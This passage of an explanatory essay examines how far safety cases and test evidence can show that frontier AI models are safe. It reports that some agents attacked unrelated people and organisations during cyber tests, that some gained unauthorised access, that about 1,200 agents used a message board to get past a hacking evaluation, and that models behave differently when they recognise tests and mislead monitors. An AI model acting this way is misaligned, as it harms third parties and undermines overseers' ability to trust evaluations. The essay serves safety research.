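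*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts most of Leveson's recommendations but replies that mature safety case regimes, such as Britain's, had already adopted most of them. The Nimrod's safety case was also British, so good practice in some industries had evidently not spread to others.

Hawkins proposes a new six-stage method for writing safety cases. The developer begins with a small part of the argument that the system's hazards are under control, and treats each claim as a proposal that may turn out to be false. In the next three stages, the developer looks for challenges to that part and deals with them before adding more. Reasons for confidence go into a separate argument, as in the earlier work at York. The fifth stage is an independent review, and the sixth keeps the safety case up to date as the system changes.

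Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the developer had called impossible. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Discovering that GS Yuasa's scanners could not show debris, for example, would have undercut the inspection results without showing that any battery was defective. One way to find undercutting challenges is to ask how likely a result would be if the claim were false.

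The method addresses the complaint about timing, because a developer who finds a problem early can still change the design cheaply. Looking for problems early may also reduce bias, since Rae and Alexander suggest that people are less likely to find problems when they have no time or money to fix them, or when a problem would contradict what they have already told others. But the developer still chooses which challenges to raise, and a team convinced that its system is safe could raise only weak ones at every stage. Hawkins again illustrates the method with the insulin pump. This example makes the method easier to follow but can't show whether it would have caught the faults in a case like the Nimrod's.

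### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little evidence about whether safety cases reduce accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", even though all three work in the field. The main review of how effective safety cases are relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

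This doesn't show that safety cases fail. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either, partly because companies rarely publish their safety cases and nobody is likely to pay to develop the same system twice under different rules. They also think that whether safety cases have any effect is the wrong question, since safety cases at least use money that could have been spent on something else. The useful comparison is with alternatives, such as standards that tell engineers exactly what to do.

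Accident records are unlikely to settle that comparison soon. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and safety cases would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a major accident is 37% without safety cases and 61% with them. Such a decade is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with safety cases, which makes it weak evidence that they work. As Wilkinson notes, their effect is also hard to separate from everything else that affects the accident rate.

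## What evidence can show in safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to adopt safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them. But relying on test results is harder for these developers than it was for the engineers at Sizewell B.

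The protection system at Sizewell B has one task, and engineers can study how often each kind of emergency arises. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text, and people find new uses for it after release, so nobody can list the demands it will face or say how common each will be. Without those frequencies, a developer can't turn test results into a failure rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in real use is still an open research problem.

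Developers also release new versions every few months or sooner. Further training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so each version needs either new tests or a good argument that it is no worse than the last one.

Standards for cars and aircraft software tell a developer how much work to do for a given level of risk, even if the link between that work and the failure rate is doubtful. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no such standard. So developers have to decide for themselves how much work is enough.

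### Seven parts of a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case follows a published template for an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot cause a certain harm. Its main claim is that deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two smaller ones: that the model, even without safeguards, would not make attackers better at familiar kinds of attack, and that it poses no risk of new kinds.

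Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on noticing such an attack after release and taking the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect every new kind of attack within one day, and the developer must then update the safety case within five days and switch the model off within one more.

Each of these three claims needs two probabilities: how likely the claim is given its evidence, and how likely it is that the evidence is trustworthy. A seventh is for the assumption that the three claims together are enough. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues made up values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying all seven gives 17% confidence that the developer can take the model offline in time. The doubts, meaning the gaps between each probability and 100%, add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence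 is zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked out the confidence, p, that the developer would need in each of the seven parts to reach 95% overall, if all were equally certain. Multiplying the confidences requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. Adding the doubts requires 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p is 99.29%. They think it would be extremely difficult to justify such high confidence in any of these claims, and a whole safety case would have many more parts. With 70 parts, each would need about 99.93%.

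The calculation assumes that every part must be true. Multiplying also assumes that the parts are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt, since the same team and budget may support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. Dependence could help here, because if the parts tended to be true or false together, the overall confidence could be as high as the confidence in the weakest part, and 95% in each might be enough. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of adding the doubts, but adding them gives a valid minimum for the overall confidence however the parts are related. Seven equally certain parts would therefore need at most about 99.3% confidence each.

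Diverse lines of evidence for the same part could lower the requirement further. If two independent lines would each be enough to establish a claim, and the developer is 91.5% sure of each, the chance that both are wrong is 0.7%, which gives the required 99.3%. With three lines, about 81% confidence in each would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for such support, as long as the lines rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. That condition is strict, because even a 1% chance that all the lines share a fatal flaw exceeds the 0.7% of doubt allowed. For example, a model that behaves differently when tested could undermine every behavioural test at once.

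A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that the probability of harm above a given level is no higher than some limit. High confidence would then be easier to reach, as it was at Sizewell B, but the model would be just as dangerous.

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them, using language models in place of human experts. Outsiders could rerun the procedure and read the reasoning, which they can't do with a human expert's private judgement. But a procedure can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, and models with similar training may make similar mistakes.

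Barrett and colleagues also give a formula for deciding which doubts to investigate first, once the developer has dealt with any that threaten the argument's logic:

priority = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in confidence from ruling it out) / effort

In the example, new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks, so the doubt about monitoring is given a 75% chance of being justified. Ruling it out would raise overall confidence by 8 percentage points, and the effort is rated 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures give the doubt a priority score of 1.38, compared with 0.85 for a doubt about whether staff under pressure would shut the model down.

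Because the formula adds the two quantities, it can rank a doubt highly even if that doubt has no effect on the main claim. A doubt that was certain to be justified but made no difference to overall confidence would score 1.67 for the same effort, ahead of the doubt about monitoring. Multiplying the two quantities would avoid this. Barrett and colleagues allow developers to weight the terms differently and recommend checking how much the weights change the ranking.

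### Arguing from a lack of problems

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. They mainly object that these cases usually argue that a finished model is safe because tests have not found a problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one step in showing that they are safe. For an AI model, similar decisions might include changing its training to limit what it learns about biological or chemical weapons. Before development starts, managers might also consider the risks of a design whose reasoning would be hard for people to follow.

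These decisions affect the model itself, so they can reduce the actual risk. But they are good evidence of safety only if people know that they work. Aircraft engineers have decades of experience, while AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. When Anthropic investigated why one of its models misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task, it could not find a single root cause. So developers still need to test the finished model, however carefully they trained it.

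Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion that evidence about a developer's organisation and training culture matters only for less capable models. They argue that a safe organisation may matter most for the most capable models, because nobody fully understands how those models work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired. On their view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a decision, which Leveson also warned about.

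York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Ibrahim Habli, Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2025, is a broader alternative. It considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and covers the whole system and its setting as well as the AI model, so even an excellent test record for the model would support only part of the argument.

### When a model recognises the test

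Unlike a protection system, an AI model can sometimes tell a simulated emergency from a real one. Suppose an unsafe model would do something harmful in 8% of test scenarios. Its chance of getting through 100 scenarios without a failure is about 1 in 4,200, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. Now suppose the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it has a 90% chance of recognising each scenario, its chance of a clean record rises to 45%. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each one, its chance of a clean record is 92%.

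Running more scenarios would eventually expose such a model, but not one that recognised the whole set as tests, perhaps because the scenarios had a common style. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of recognising the whole set, it has at least a 5% chance of passing any number of scenarios, so a clean record can multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most 20.

In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. UK AISI could not conclude that they never would, because the models might have behaved differently if they knew they were being tested, and the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

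*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger comparison of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to attack somebody else instead. When a model held back, they also read its written reasoning to see why.

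| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
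| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). This is because the newer models considered the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

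GPT-5.5 also has a clean record, but it mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles. Its record is evidence that it could not complete an attack in these exercises, not that it would refuse to carry one out. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both made attempts, so a safety case that relied on GPT-5.5's record would have been misleading about them.

A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it received as fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had thought real people could be harmed, so the 32% could be too high. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the model's higher attack rate a month earlier, based on tests run before the model's public release.

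Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions that nothing is real. In an earlier test, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated while acting against them. A developer who excused every failure in a simulation also couldn't learn from those failures.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated that earlier test in simulation and edited the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its work to make clearer that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked directly, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but when allowed to carry on working, it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.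 Most of the other models they tested also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm if asked.

The measured rate of harmful behavior also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's exercises, the rates for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Nobody knows how often real use resembles either set of scenarios, so none of these percentages measures how often the models would fail in deployment.

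Monitors can be misled as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and look for reckless behaviour. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A developer who treated a model's good behaviour and a monitor's approval as independent evidence would be overconfident if the monitor relied on the model's own account.

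### Tests that do harm themselves

Evaluators use simulations partly because some tests of real capabilities have gone wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which models had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled, so that UK AISI could find out what the models could do. During one of these tests in July 2026, agents (models that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

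Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute no longer provides open internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment gave them access. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that the models might misbehave so seriously.

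In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the incident, and they described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

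Good's theorem assumes that making an observation does no damage, so it does not cover tests like these. The 500 tests of the good-or-bad system were worth £8.3 million when a failure in testing did no harm. Suppose each failure did £10 million of harm, as it would in service. The tests would produce an average of 0.545 failures, or £5.45 million of harm, and their value would drop to about £2.8 million. If the assessor stopped at the first failure, the average harm would be only £1.4 million, but somebody would have to notice the failure straight away. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August, after its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it.

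Isolation is a better protection. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI ran its later exercises entirely in simulation, so the models could not affect anything outside. But in those exercises GPT-6 Astra usually treated its results as fabricated, which made its behaviour harder to interpret. Evaluators therefore have to make a test safe without making it so artificial that the results provide little evidence about real use.

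Anthropic has since added tests for the kinds of behaviour it found, strengthened its monitoring, and set requirements for outside partners who test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Some of these changes could reduce actual risk. The newer models' better results are consistent with that, but nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

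### Proofs that led to repairs

AI models can also help people find and repair faults in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

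The proofs show, for example, that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof covers all of these inputs, which are too many to test one by one, so nobody has to estimate how often each occurs in real use. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it patched them before completing the proof. The patches can lower the actual risk for everyone who installs them. The proofs give people a reason to trust the patched version, but only for the properties Claude proved, since a library with no memory errors can still give wrong answers.

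A frontier model is harder to repair this way. A memory error has a precise definition and usually a cause in particular lines of code. "Acts only against permitted targets" is much harder to define for every situation a model might meet, and when a model breaks the rule, there may be no single line to correct. The developer usually has to train the model further and then test whether the new version is better, using tests the model may recognise.

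### What developers and the law require

Developers' frameworks include safety cases, but this does not settle how much evidence a safety case should contain. Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how frontier AI developers should assess confidence. They recommend assigning outsiders to find flaws in the safety case, since developers are likely to have blind spots about their own systems.

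Under the Assurance 2.0 method, once somebody raises a doubt, the main claim counts as unsupported until the developer has either ruled the doubt out or accepted it as a remaining risk. If the doubt proves justified, the developer must change the system, the argument or both.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise relies on developers to write and publish their own safety protocols.

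California's law does not set a level of confidence or specify which test result must stop a release. A developer that promises in its framework to withhold any model that fails a certain test has to keep that promise, but one that promises only to take test results into account has much more freedom to release the model anyway.
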